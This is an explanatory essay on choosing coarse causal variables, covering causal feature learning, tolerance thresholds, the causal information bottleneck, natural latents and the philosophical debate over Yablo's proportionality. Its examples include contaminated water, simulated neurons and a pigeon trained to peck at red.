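Clustering the recordings by appearance would have split each group in two, depending on whether the unresponsive neurons were in rhythm. That rhythm is irrelevant only because the pictures don't affect it. Chalupka and colleagues suggest that something like the animal's hunger might cause it. If so, a researcher who varied hunger instead of pictures would have to include the rhythm in the effect variable.

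The four groups of images and four groups of recordings are the fundamental cause and the fundamental effect. A neuroscientist may care about only part of the response, such as whether there was a pulse. For such cases, Chalupka and colleagues define subsidiary variables, which are strictly coarser versions of the fundamental cause and effect that meet two conditions:

1. All the fundamental causes within one cell of the subsidiary cause give the subsidiary effect the same probabilities.
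2. Different cells of the subsidiary cause give it different probabilities.

Each question about the recording then has its own cause:

| Question about the recording | Groups of images |
|---|---|
| Was there a pulse? | Horizontal bar; no horizontal bar |
| Was there a 30-hertz rhythm? | Vertical bar; no vertical bar |
| Were there both? | Both bars; all other images |
| Was there any response? | No bars; one kind of bar; both bars |

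Images with only a horizontal bar and images with only a vertical bar belong to the same group under the last question, because either kind produces some response with probability 0.8. They belong to different groups under the questions about pulses and rhythms.

The presence of a vertical bar is a good variable for the rhythm, because the rhythm occurs with probability 0.8 when the picture has a vertical bar and 0 when it doesn't, whatever else the picture contains. But it is a bad variable for the pulse, because a picture with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. Showing a vertical bar is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, with no single effect on the pulse.

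Averaging does not solve this problem, because the average depends on which images the experimenter uses. Half of the images with a vertical bar also have a horizontal one, as do half of those without a vertical bar, so the average chance of a pulse is 0.4 either way. If a horizontal bar instead appeared in nine out of ten images with a vertical bar and in one out of ten of the others, the average chance would be 0.72 with a vertical bar and 0.08 without one, and the vertical bar would seem to cause pulses.

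The second condition excludes unnecessary distinctions. Someone could divide the images into those with only a horizontal bar, those with both bars and those with no horizontal bar. The first two groups have the same chance of a pulse, so they should be merged.

The algorithm finds the subsidiary variables by going through every coarser version of the fundamental effect. For each version, it adds up the probabilities of the merged effect states and groups the causes that give the same totals. By the lemma, the resulting cause is never finer than the fundamental one. Four effect states have 13 coarser versions that still make some distinction. In this simulation, ten of these give a coarser cause, while the other three still need all four groups of images. The computation grows quickly with the number of effect states, because ten states would have 115,973 such versions.

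Chalupka and colleagues note that almost all systems have no subsidiary causes. If the probabilities in the table were random numbers, totals such as 0.16 + 0.64 and 0.80 would almost never match, and even a coarser effect would normally need every cell of the fundamental cause. They therefore treat pairs of subsidiary causes that do not interact as strong evidence of separate physical mechanisms. Two subsidiary causes do not interact when the probability of each combined outcome is the product of the separate probabilities, as with the bars, where 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

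### How close counts as the same

The definitions require exactly equal probabilities, but estimates from data almost never match. Analysts therefore merge groups whose probabilities differ by no more than a set tolerance, as in the skin-conductance example. Changing the tolerance can change the groups even when the effect stays the same.

Suppose that silt slightly raises the chance of stomach illness, from 0.40 to 0.42 in water with germs and from 0.02 to 0.03 in water without them. The number of groups then depends on the tolerance:

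| Tolerance | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | Four, by germs and cloudiness |
| 0.015 | Three, with the two kinds of germ-free water merged |
| 0.05 | Two, by germs |
| 0.5 | One |

The grouping also depends on the amount of data. With only a few hundred drinkers of each kind of water, a study would probably miss the difference between 0.40 and 0.42 and put all water with germs in one group, whether cloudy or clear.

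Grouping microstates whose risks are within a tolerance of each other is also not a consistent rule. With a tolerance of 0.05, a risk of 0.02 counts as the same as 0.06, and 0.06 as the same as 0.10, but 0.02 does not count as the same as 0.10. The groups then depend on the order in which an algorithm merges microstates, or on whether it allows such chains.

The lemma about functions of an effect still holds under some tolerances but not others. For the simulated neurons, Chalupka and colleagues merged clusters when the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, fell below a threshold. Combining outcomes never increases this divergence, so two microstates that are close enough for a detailed effect are also close enough for a coarser one. A tolerance on each separate probability does not guarantee this. For example, a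 clinic might use ten stomach diagnoses and ten skin diagnoses, and one water sample might make each stomach diagnosis 0.01 more likely than another sample does and each skin diagnosis 0.01 less likely. A tolerance of 0.02 per diagnosis would treat the samples as the same, but the total probability of a stomach diagnosis differs by 0.10, which exceeds the tolerance.

Applying the tolerance also took some judgement in practice. Chalupka and colleagues say that when only a few clusters remain, it is best to group them by hand. In the climate study, the algorithm looked for four groups of winds and four of temperatures, a choice Chalupka calls "rather arbitrary". He repeated the analysis with between 2 and 16 groups. Two or three groups were too few to isolate El Niño, and with larger numbers the algorithm picked out smaller and smaller subsets of the same El Niño maps. He also shuffled the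 data in time to remove any link between wind and temperature. The wind maps then formed a single group, as they should, but the temperature maps formed three or four, depending on whether probabilities of 0.24 to 0.26 counted as equal to 0.27.

Other methods build this choice into the objective. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, look for a coarse variable V of the microstates X that minimises

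I(X; V) − β · I_c(Y | do(V)).

The first term is how much information V keeps about the microstates, and the second is how much control over the effect Y someone gains by setting V, both in bits. β sets how much detail is worth keeping for each bit of control. Suppose all eight kinds of water are equally common and nothing confounds their effects. Sorting the samples by germs keeps 1 bit of information and gives about 0.19 bits of control over stomach illness. Sorting them by lead also keeps 1 bit but gives only about 0.04 bits of control over learning difficulty. With β = 10, the germ variable scores better than putting all samples in one group, but the lead variable scores worse, so we would keep the first and discard the second.

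Shalizi and Crutchfield call the value of β an ad hoc choice in the earlier, non-causal version of this method. They show that as β grows without limit, the method should return the exact partition, which loses no predictive information. They think a finite β suits practical data compression, but the exact partition is better for representing the causal structure of a natural process.

*Coarsening Linear Non-Gaussian Causal Models with Cycles* (2026) reports a systematic test of different thresholds, although its method groups whole variables instead of microstates. The method keeps an estimated causal link only if it is stronger than the threshold, then groups variables that influence each other in loops. With ten simulated variables, a threshold near zero kept so many false links that all ten ended up in one group, while a threshold near one left each variable in its own group. Thresholds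 in a band between these extremes gave the correct number of groups.

In the water example, too, a range of tolerances gives the same two groups. Silt changes the risk of illness by at most 0.02, while the risks for water with and without germs differ by at least 0.37, so the tolerance can be anything from 0.02 to just under 0.37. If silt changed the risk as much as germs did, no tolerance would separate the samples by germs alone.

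## What happens when many effects count at once?

A variable used for several effects must separate any two microstates that influence at least one of those effects differently. The coarsest partition that does this is the product of the causal partitions for the individual effects. Adding another effect can therefore split existing cells but never merge them.

### Counting the cells

In the water example, a parent who worries about both stomach illness and learning difficulties needs four cells, because the water may contain germs, lead, both or neither. If the parent also runs the treatment plant and worries about its filters, each of the eight microstates gets its own cell, so the variable is no longer coarse.

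If each new yes/no effect splits every cell in two, k effects give 2ᵏ cells. For example, if 100 effects each depended on a different pixel of a 10-by-10 black-and-white image, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible images would have its own cell.

A tolerance limits the number of cells. Each microstate gives each yes/no effect a probability between 0 and 1, so k effects place the microstate at a point in a k-dimensional cube. Cutting every side of the cube into intervals of length e gives 1/e intervals per effect and (1/e)ᵏ boxes in total. Microstates in the same box differ by at most e in the probability of any effect, so a researcher can treat each box as a cell. The maximum number of cells is then:

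| Number of effects | e = 0.1 | e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 64,000,000 |

Grouping by box is a consistent rule, unlike grouping any two microstates within e of each other, but it can separate probabilities as close as 0.399 and 0.401.

The actual number of cells is often far lower than this maximum. With e = 0.1, the three effects in the water example could produce up to 1,000 cells but produce only eight. Or suppose lead is the only contaminant, and six health problems each become more likely as its concentration rises. Each probability can then cross from one interval to the next at most nine times, so the six effects divide the range of concentrations at no more than 54 points. That gives at most 55 cells instead of a million. The number of cells depends less on how many effects people care about than on how many separate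 features of the microstate those effects respond to.

Taking the product can also miss how effects occur together. Suppose one water sample gives a fifth of drinkers both fever and vomiting, while another gives a fifth only fever and a different fifth only vomiting. Each symptom has a probability of 0.2 with either sample, so the two samples share a cell in the product. But only the first sample produces patients with both symptoms, who may need different treatment. Someone who cares about the combination has to count it as an effect too. The partition for the combined record of both symptoms is always at least as fine as the product, because each symptom is a function of that record.

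### The coarsest partition that loses no causal information

The fundamental cause in causal feature learning is a product over many effects. If the detailed effect J has n possible states, each state j defines a yes/no effect, "J is in state j". Two cause states belong to the same fundamental cell exactly when they share a cell for each of the n effects.

In their Sufficient Causal Description theorem, Chalupka and colleagues prove that the fundamental cause and effect are the coarsest pair that loses no causal information. The main claim follows almost directly from the definitions. P(j | man(i)) is the same for every microstate i in a cause cell and every microstate j in an effect cell, so one number per pair of cells is enough to recover it. A coarser partition would merge two microstates with different probabilities, and one number could not be right for both.

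For the effect, they also prove a statistical version. Suppose an experimenter shows the same picture many times and records the response each time. The probability of the whole set of recordings is

p₁^(n₁) × p₂^(n₂) × … × p_M^(n_M),

where n_m is the number of recordings in effect cell m and p_m is the probability of any single microstate in that cell. The experimenter can therefore keep the counts and throw away the recordings without losing any evidence about these probabilities. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. Chalupka and colleagues do not prove the same thing for the cause, because that would require a probability for each intervention, and they prefer not to assume one.

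They also claim that no coarser partition of the effect is sufficient, which is true only if the probabilities can vary freely. In the earlier example, illness always begins twice as often on Mondays as on Tuesdays, so the two days belong to different fundamental cells. But a clinic that merged them would have just as much evidence about which water its patients drank, because the ratio between the days never changes.

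The theorem only covers information about the recorded effect J. If J includes illness but not learning difficulties, the fundamental cause leaves out lead.

### When the product has independent parts

Subsidiary variables are rare, but pairs of them that do not interact suggest independent mechanisms. In the simulated neurons, the product of "has a horizontal bar" and "has a vertical bar" is the whole fundamental cause.

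Independent mechanisms make a large product easy to describe. Suppose that, for any given water sample, illness, learning difficulty and clogging occur independently. A table with the probability of each of the eight combinations of outcomes for each of the eight kinds of water has 64 entries, but six numbers, two for each effect, are enough to fill it in. With ten contaminants that each had their own effect, the table would have more than a million entries, and 20 numbers would be enough.

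Independence also reduces the number of experiments needed. A researcher who knew that the three mechanisms did not interact could estimate all six numbers from two kinds of water, one with none of the three features and one with all of them. Without that knowledge, the researcher would have to test all eight kinds.

An interaction removes much of this saving. If lead weakened people's resistance to germs, "contains germs" would no longer have a single effect on illness. Predicting illness would then require knowing about both contaminants.

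### Trading detail for relevance

Most systems do not divide so neatly, and an exact description may be too large to use. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of information theory in machine learning, notes that most distributions lack an exact minimal sufficient statistic. In the finite systems discussed here, an exact partition always exists, but it may be no coarser than the microstates, in which case any coarser variable loses some information.

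The information bottleneck is a method for deciding which information to discard when compressing data. In the older theory of compression, an engineer first had to specify how bad each kind of error was. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, point out that this amounts to choosing by hand which features matter. They suggest instead choosing a second variable Y and keeping whatever helps to predict it. For a recording of speech, Y might be the transcript, which would make the words matter, or the speaker's identity, which would make the voice matter.

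Their method looks for a summary V of the microstates X that minimises

I(X; V) − β · I(V; Y).

The causal version in the previous section has the same form, but its second term measures control over Y instead of information about it. The best summary satisfies

p(v | x) = p(v) / Z(x, β) · exp(−β · D[p(y | x) ‖ p(y | v)]),

where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A microstate x is more likely to go into cell v if the cell is common and if its outcomes resemble those of x. Cells can therefore overlap, with one microstate belonging partly to several of them. At β = 0, everything goes into a single cell, and a larger β makes the boundaries sharper.

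We can apply this to the water example by letting Y be all three outcomes together, under the same assumptions as in the previous section. If the outcomes occur independently for any given sample, germs and lead still give about 0.19 and 0.04 bits at a cost of one bit each, and cloudiness gives about 0.21 bits at the same cost. If we consider only partitions based on one or more of these features, the best choice depends on β:

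| β | Features kept | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 4.9 | None | 1 |
| 4.9 to 5.4 | Cloudiness | 2 |
| 5.4 to 25.4 | Cloudiness and germs | 4 |
| Above about 25.4 | All three | 8 |

The method keeps cloudiness first and lead last, although cloudiness only clogs filters and lead harms children. This happens because the method measures in bits how much information a feature gives about the outcomes, without accounting for how much people care about those outcomes.

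Simoes and colleagues explain the need for the causal version with a mouse gene that can mutate at four positions and may affect body mass. Laboratory mice are heavier than mice from wild-derived strains and also have different mutations. The ordinary bottleneck would therefore keep information about mutations that indicate a mouse's strain, even if they had no effect on its weight.

Giving up detail makes interventions on V ambiguous, because microstates in the same cell can now have different effects. Simoes and colleagues average over the microstates in the cell, with weights the researcher chooses. In practice, they give all microstates equal weight before grouping them. If we keep only cloudiness and germs, the cell for clear, germ-free water contains one microstate with lead and one without. With equal weights, setting V to this cell gives a 0.125 chance of learning difficulty. If only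 a tenth of the water in this cell contains lead and we weight the microstates to match, the chance is 0.065.

The bottleneck can therefore keep a variable coarse when many effects count, but someone still has to choose the effects and β, and in the causal version also the weights.

### Keeping what distant places share

Another way to stay coarse is to keep only the information that shows up in many parts of the world. The idea comes from the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has two parts in the summary on LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* page, part of an online forum about rationality and AI:

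- For most systems, the information that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself, and these simple summaries are the concepts people use.
- Many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

Natural latents turn part of this hypothesis into mathematics. A latent variable is one that nobody measures directly and that people infer from data. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Suppose, for example, that the two parts are large jugs filled from the same well-stirred tank. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

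- **Mediation:** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). If we know the concentration of everything dissolved in the tank, examining one jug tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** each part alone determines Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). We can work out the tank's concentrations from either jug.

Their example is a gas in equilibrium. Its temperature is approximately a natural latent, because any sizeable portion of the gas is enough to estimate the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the remaining details of well-separated portions are nearly independent.

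Their main theorem states that any variable Λ that meets the mediation condition determines any variable Λ′ that meets the redundancy condition. Once we fix the value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent. We can still calculate Λ′ from either part, and the two answers always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

If Alice's variable is natural, it is therefore a function of any variable that Bob could use to explain the connection between the two parts. If Bob's is natural too, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, because conditioning on either one makes the two parts independent. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part must determine Alice's variable,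 which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch almost always has the same median, unless the coin is nearly fair. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of roughly 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

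Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know it. A natural latent also does not have to be coarse. If X₁ and X₂ are two copies of the same book, their natural latent is the entire text. The first part of the natural abstraction hypothesis is the empirical claim that most of the world resembles the gas more than the books.

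As evidence that concepts do converge, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. This is good evidence that people share concepts, but people also share needs and ways of acting, so it does not show whether their concepts depend on those.

### Does this remove the chosen effect?

Natural latents depend on how someone divides the world into parts, but not on any one effect. For example, if we treat the first jug as the cause and the second as the effect, the observational partition groups states of the first jug that give the same predictions about the second.

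Suppose the second jug replaces stomach illness as the effect variable, and the first jug's states are grouped by the predictions they give about it. If Λ is an exact natural latent, this grouping is the same as the partition Λ defines on the first jug. Two states with the same Λ give the same predictions by mediation, and two states with different Λ give different predictions because, by redundancy, the second jug also determines Λ.

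The second jug is a much broader effect than stomach illness. Let Y be any outcome that depends only on the contents of the second jug. For a state x₁ of the first jug,

P(Y | x₁) = Σ P(Y | x₂) · P(x₂ | Λ = f₁(x₁)), summed over the states x₂ of the second jug.

Two states with the same Λ therefore give the same prediction for Y, whether Y is illness, learning difficulty, clogging or an effect nobody has considered yet. Someone who has tested the first jug needs only Λ to predict what will happen to people who drink from the second.

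Λ is not enough for outcomes that depend on the first jug directly. If a flake of lead paint falls into that jug, it may harm whoever drinks from it. Λ does not reflect the flake, because the second jug contains no trace of it.

Changing the parts can also change the latent variable. Suppose the jugs come from taps in two streets that share a reservoir, and only one street has lead pipes. The natural latent then includes germs from the reservoir but not the lead, since we can't learn about the lead from the other street's water.

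The guarantee also covers only agents whose variables explain the whole connection between the parts. If Bob cares only about learning difficulties and tracks only lead, his variable does not explain why germs turn up in both jugs or in neither. The theorem therefore does not apply to him, and Alice's variable is not a function of his.

Natural latents are also about prediction, not intervention. If two jugs are filled from the same tank, the lead in one helps predict the lead in the other, but adding lead to the first would not put any in the second. To change the lead in both at once, someone would have to treat the tank.

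Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, also starts from variables that the agents already agree exist. *Condensation and relevance*, a 2026 essay, compares a condensed model to a data structure built to answer a set of queries, with the agreed variables as the queries. It also describes a case in which whether a concept appears depends on how the data are divided into variables. In the version of the theory that measures message length, a single coin flip always takes at least one bit to record, so knowing the coin's bias does not shorten the record and the theory leaves the bias out. If each variable is a batch of several flips, knowing the bias does shorten the record, and the theory includes it. The essay treats this as a flaw and suggests repairing it by letting symbols count for different amounts toward a message's length.

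In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) look for coarse causal variables without choosing a target. They want a causal abstraction, a mapping from a detailed causal model to a coarser one that gives matching answers for a stated set of interventions. They assume that all influence among the detailed variables passes through a small number of hidden factors. For example, if 50 genes could each influence 50 others directly, a model would have up to 2,500 links to learn. If the influence passed through two factors, it would have at most 200.

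They prove that the factors then form a causal abstraction. To show that the data determine the factors up to relabelling, they also assume that each factor has "anchors", detailed variables that influence it and no other factor, or that it alone influences. They tested the method on simulated systems with known answers and examined what it found in a neural network trained on arithmetic.

This method does not need a target because it counts every detailed variable as a possible effect. Its variables stay coarse because it assumes there are far fewer factors than genes. If each gene influenced the others in its own way, the method would need about as many factors as genes.

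## Is the best cause the one proportional to its effect?

Causal feature learning selects the coarsest variable that loses no information about the chosen effect. Stephen Yablo had proposed nearly the same rule two decades earlier, in 1992, to explain how mental states can have physical effects. His condition, which he called proportionality, requires a cause to contain as much detail as its effect depends on, and no more. Philosophers still disagree about whether this condition is part of what causation is or only a reason to prefer one true causal statement to another.

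### Yablo's pigeon

In Yablo's example, a trainer has taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck at anything red and nothing else. She sees scarlet food and pecks at it. Yablo holds that the food's being red caused her to peck, and that its being scarlet did not. "Scarlet" is too narrow, because she would also have pecked at crimson food, and "coloured" is too broad, because she ignores green food.

His definitions compare a general property, such as red, with more specific versions of it, such as scarlet and crimson. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, a paper that connects Yablo's idea to CFL, sets them out for a property C, a more specific version C* and an effect E:

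- C screens off C* from E if E would still have occurred had C occurred without C*.
- C is required by E if no more general property screens it off.
- C is enough for E if it screens off all of its more specific versions.
- C is proportional to E if it is both required by E and enough for E.

Sophie would still have pecked at food that was red but not scarlet, so red screens off scarlet, and the pecking doesn't require scarlet. The pecking does require red, because no more general property screens red off. If the food had been brightly coloured but not red, for instance, it might have been green, and Sophie would have left it alone. Red is also enough for the pecking, since she would have pecked at any shade of red.

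The example was meant to help explain how mental states cause actions. A decision to raise an arm is related to the exact brain state that realises it much as red is related to scarlet. If slightly different brain states would have realised the same decision and moved the arm in the same way, the decision may be the proportional cause.

### One criterion among several

James Woodward brought proportionality into his interventionist theory, in which X causes Y if, in some circumstances, an intervention on X would change Y. A variable that lists hundreds of shades and a variable with only the values "red" and "not red" both meet this condition, because changing the food from taupe to scarlet makes Sophie peck. Woodward uses proportionality to choose between them. In his 2010 version, the cause variable should convey accurate information about when the effect takes each of its values, and no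 other information. The list of shades conveys too much, because it distinguishes scarlet from crimson, and that difference doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks.

Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, points out that researchers who describe the same system with different variables often reach different conclusions about what causes what. He assumes that some choices are better than others and defends several criteria for making them. The literature on variable choice includes at least these, besides proportionality:

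- Stability: the causal relation should survive many changes in background conditions.
- Specificity: varying the cause should give fine control over the effect, as a dimmer does and a light switch does not.
- Exclusive values: a variable should not be able to take two of its values at once.
- Distinctness: cause and effect should not be logically connected, as crying and crying loudly are.
- Well-defined interventions: setting the variable should amount to a clear manipulation. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, ties this to whether the causal effect under study is itself well defined, which rules out total cholesterol in some studies.
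- Naturalness: the variable should match real divisions in nature. Some metaphysicians demand this, but Woodward tries to do without it.

In *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, McDonald separates criteria that apply to a variable by itself, such as having mutually exclusive values, from those that concern its relations to other variables. Proportionality and stability are relational, so it makes no sense to ask whether "red" is proportional without naming the effect.

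The criteria can conflict, and researchers often have few variables to choose from. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* calls this shortage the "tyranny of availability" and argues that scientists should justify their choice of variables by the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques.

### The pigeon on the hue circle

A hue can be written as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees, where 0 and 360 are the same red. Suppose red runs from 340 degrees through 0 to 20 for Sophie, who always pecks at red hues and never at others. Scarlet is at about 8 degrees, crimson at about 348 and cyan at 180.

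These hues are the microstates. If setting the food to each hue in a cell of a partition results in the same probability of pecking, an intervention that puts the food in that cell has a determinate effect, a term from work by Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines. Otherwise the intervention is an ambiguous manipulation, like showing the simulated neurons a vertical bar.

| Partition of the hues | Pecking probabilities in each cell | Result |
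|---|---|---|
| Every hue separately | 1 or 0 | Determinate, but finer than necessary |
| Scarlet; other reds; everything else | 1; 1; 0 | Determinate, but finer than necessary |
| Red; not red | 1; 0 | Determinate, and the coarsest such partition |
| Scarlet; not scarlet | 1; both 0 and 1 | Ambiguous |
| All hues together | Both 0 and 1 | Ambiguous |

CFL's causal partition has the cells "red" and "not red". The partition "scarlet or not scarlet" is faulty mostly because "not scarlet" covers both crimson and cyan.

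*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* shows that "enough for" and "has a determinate effect" are equivalent here. If a cell is enough for the effect, it screens off every hue inside it, so each hue gives the same probability as the cell. Conversely, if all the hues in a cell give the same probability, so does any smaller group of them, and the cell therefore screens off that group. "Required by" corresponds to choosing the coarsest partition. A proportional cause variable is then the coarsest variable whose values all have determinate effects, which is what CFL looks for.

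The match also extends Yablo's definitions to probabilistic effects. If Sophie pecked at orange food (hues between 21 and 45 degrees) half the time, the proportional variable would have three values: red, orange and everything else. If her pecking instead declined gradually with distance from 0 degrees, at the same rate in both directions, the partition would group each hue with its mirror image, such as 350 with 10. So there may be no word for a proportional variable.

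Requiring determinate effects also answers an argument that Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober made in 2007. They imagined a macro-variable with two values. For each value, half of the microstates give the effect a probability of 0.3 and the other half a probability of 0.9. Switching between the two values leaves the average at 0.6, so they concluded that the macro-variable makes no difference, even though the microstates do. But, as with the bar images, the average depends on which microstates the experimenter picks, so the macro-variable has no determinate effect.

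### No ranking without an effect

Suppose the trainer has two more pigeons, one taught to peck only at scarlet and the other at any warm colour. All three birds peck at the same piece of scarlet food. The proportional cause is "red" for Sophie, "scarlet" for the scarlet-trained bird and "warm" for the third. Whether "red" is a better description of the food than "scarlet" therefore depends on which bird's behaviour we want to explain, just as the best grouping of the water samples depended on the chosen effect. Woodward accepts that this choice partly reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks any theory of explanation has to allow for that.

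Proportionality also ranks only coarser and finer descriptions of the same thing. *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2016) distinguishes these from explanations that describe a mechanism. Pressing the accelerator explains why a car speeds up, and so does an account of what each engine part then does. The longer account answers more questions, including what would happen if a part failed. Proportionality doesn't make the shorter one better, just as it gives no reason to stop studying how germs cause illness once we know that they do.

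### Is the finer cause false?

Yablo's strongest claim is that scarlet did not cause the pecking at all. McDonald calls this strong proportionality and contrasts it with weak proportionality, on which the condition only helps us choose among explanations. The two views face different objections.

Shapiro and Sober criticised the strong view in 2012 with a simple function. Suppose Y depends on X, and both X = 3 and X = 22 produce Y = 6. If X is 3, then "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is more detailed than necessary, because 22 would have produced the same result. Yet it seems wrong to call the statement false, and Woodward agrees. His summary of his later account, *Proportionality* (2021), distinguishes two faults in causal claims. A claim is false if it asserts a dependence that doesn't exist, for example that any coloured food would make Sophie peck. A claim can also omit a dependence that does exist,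 as "scarlet" leaves out the other reds. Omission comes in degrees and doesn't make a claim false.

Everyday causal claims raise a similar problem. Socrates died because he drank hemlock, but he would also have died if he had eaten the leaves. Strong proportionality seems to imply that drinking hemlock didn't kill him but consuming it did. McDonald defends the strong view by arguing that speakers assume a background range of possibilities when they make a causal claim. Someone who tells the story of Socrates normally has only two possibilities in mind, that he drinks the hemlock or that he doesn't. Relative to these, drinking it is proportional to his death. Listeners fill in this background because they expect a speaker to mention only what is relevant. Other critics of the strong view reply that people agree about such cases without being told the background, so their judgments can't depend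 on it.

McDonald's defence is plausible for Socrates, because the story does not specify the alternatives. It works less well for Shapiro and Sober's function, because their example includes 22 as a possible value. Their objection therefore still applies to strong proportionality, but not to the weak view.

The strong view has also become somewhat less appealing as an account of the mind. According to causal exclusion arguments, if physical causes already account for our movements, mental causes play no role. Some philosophers reply that causes must be proportional to their effects, which would favour the mental cause. In *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, McDonnell (2017) examines two such replies, calls their reliance on proportionality "a bug", and argues that the problem affects any reply of this kind.

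Much of this dispute rests on which statements sound true to philosophers. Woodward wrote in 2021 that he knew of no study that had asked ordinary people about the red and scarlet explanations. He knew of one related series of experiments, by Lien and Cheng in 2000, which found that considerations like proportionality strongly influenced people's causal judgments. This suggests that people care about proportionality, but leaves open whether they regard less proportional claims as false or merely as less good.

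### Red or not red, scarlet or cyan

Franklin-Hall argues that proportionality fails even as a virtue of explanations. A variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan, satisfies Woodward's 2010 conditions as well as "red or not red" does. Sophie pecks when the food is scarlet and doesn't when it is cyan, so every change in the variable goes with a change in the effect. The same is true of any variable that pairs the exact shade the food had with an exact shade that would not have led to pecking. If we count hues in whole degrees, Sophie's red has 41 and the rest of the circle has 319, which gives 41 × 319 = 13,079 such variables. By Woodward's conditions, "red or not red" is no better than any of them.

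CFL in its original form doesn't help either, because it compares partitions of a single set of microstates, and "scarlet or cyan" leaves out most of the hues.

There are two kinds of reply. One, from McDonald, excludes the scarlet-or-cyan variable from the start because a variable's values should be exhaustive, meaning that the food must have one of them, and most food is neither scarlet nor cyan. Near a paint factory that makes only scarlet and cyan chips, however, the same variable would be exhaustive for the chips and a good cause of pecking.

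The other reply is that "scarlet or cyan" is less informative, because it gives the outcome for only two hues, whereas "red or not red" gives it for all 360. Blanchard's *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (2020) and Woodward's later account both make this point, and *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* formalizes it as a theorem. X is a determinate cause of Y if every value of X has a determinate effect on Y and at least two values have different effects. The theorem is that if X is a determinate cause of Y, then so is every refinement of X. A refinement of X is a variable whose values each fall within some value of X, with at least one in each value of X. "Scarlet or cyan" is therefore a refinement of "red or not red", but "scarlet or crimson" is not.

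A smaller group of hues within a determinate cell has the same effect as the whole cell, so every value of the refinement is determinate. The refinement also has a value within each of the two cells whose effects differ, so those two values have different effects.

The statement about red thus implies all 13,079 statements about pairs of hues, but none of them implies it. If all we know is that Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, she might be the scarlet-trained bird, for which "red" has no determinate effect. A similar result holds for statements such as "the food's being red rather than not red explains why she pecked". This answers Franklin-Hall's first objection well, because it gives a reason to prefer the coarser variable that doesn't depend on how natural the word "red" sounds.

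The theorem doesn't give the same advantage over a complete list of outcomes. Anyone who knows which hues are red can work out the list of 360 outcomes from "Sophie pecks at red and nothing else", and the statement from the list. The statement is shorter, but it contains no more information about when she pecks. According to Blanchard, Woodward's revised criterion therefore drops the requirement that every change in the cause go with a change in the effect, so it no longer prefers "red or not red" to the full list of shades. Blanchard is not convinced that Woodward had to drop this requirement. Without it, the most detailed physical description would satisfy the criterion best. Woodward replies that nobody ever has such a description.

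Woodward's revised criterion and CFL therefore disagree. CFL always picks the coarsest partition, whose advantage over the full list is that it is easier to use and needs fewer experiments.

### When the best cause becomes too broad

Franklin-Hall's second objection is instead that proportionality favors variables that are too broad. If "red" beats "scarlet" because it covers more of the ways to make Sophie peck, a still broader variable should beat "red". Suppose she would also have pecked if someone had tickled her chin or stimulated her cerebellum with an electric current. The explanation "she saw something red, or someone tickled her, or someone stimulated her brain" covers all of these, but it tells us little about what happened. Franklin-Hall makes the same point about ecologists who explain a drop in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes. On this reasoning, they should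 cite a single factor that combines foxes with floods, hunters, rabbit flu and an earthquake that buries the warrens.

She also considers whether stability could rule out such lists. Pecking at red food depends on good light, and the other causes have their own conditions, so the long list's relation to pecking depends on more background conditions than red's does. But one can write each condition into the variable, as in "red food in good light, or a tickle to a chin with working nerves". The relation is then perfectly stable, though no scientist would use such a variable.

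Blanchard replies that the step from scarlet to red differs from the step from red to the long list. "Red or not red" keeps all the information in "scarlet or cyan" and adds more. The long list loses the information that changing the colour of the food alone would have stopped Sophie from pecking. It leaves open whether someone was tickling her, and even suggests that stopping the tickling might have stopped the pecking, when nobody was tickling her. In Blanchard's terms, crimson is an alternative to both scarlet and cyan, because food can't be two of these at once, while tickling can accompany food of any colour.

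*Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation* calls this difference "bogus", because we could make the extra case exclude red food by describing it as "tickled without red food". This doesn't quite work, since being tickled without red food is still compatible with the variable's other value, "not red". But the objection does work if an experimenter does exactly one of three things in each trial: show red food, show food of another colour or tickle the bird. Tickling is then an alternative to both values, so Blanchard's rule about alternatives favours the broader variable after all. Whether tickling belongs in the variable depends on what can happen in the experiment.

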